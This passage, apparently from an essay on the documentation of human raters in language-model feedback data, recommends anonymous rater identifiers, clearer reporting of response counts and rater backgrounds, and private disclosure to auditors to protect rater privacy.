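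Kirk and colleagues make recommendations that are closer to survey practice. They want developers to attach an anonymous identifier to each judgement, as Anthropic did for its red-team conversations, and to describe the raters' backgrounds as far as privacy allows. They also want developers to state whether they asked raters to apply a fixed rule or to give their own opinion. Without this, an agreement rate is hard to interpret. An agreement rate of 73% means raters were often wrong if they were applying a rule, but may only reflect different tastes if they were giving opinions.

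Some improvements would be easy to make. Pollsters normally report how many people they approached and how many answered each question. OpenAI gave the number of respondents in its text, but its table contains only percentages. If OpenAI had noted beside the nationality figures that 18 of about 40 people answered, later authors might have been less likely to write "all crowd workers".

Publishing more detailed records would put the raters' privacy at risk, especially in a pool as small as OpenAI's. Ouyang and colleagues thanked most of their raters by name, and seven of the ten nationalities in the survey had only one rater each. If OpenAI had published every judgement along with the rater's nationality, age and education, readers could probably have worked out who had made many of them. Casper and colleagues suggest disclosing safety details privately to auditors when they are too risky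 to publish. Companies could do the same with raters' backgrounds, and an auditor could then check whether Filipino and American raters had chosen differently and publish only the result.
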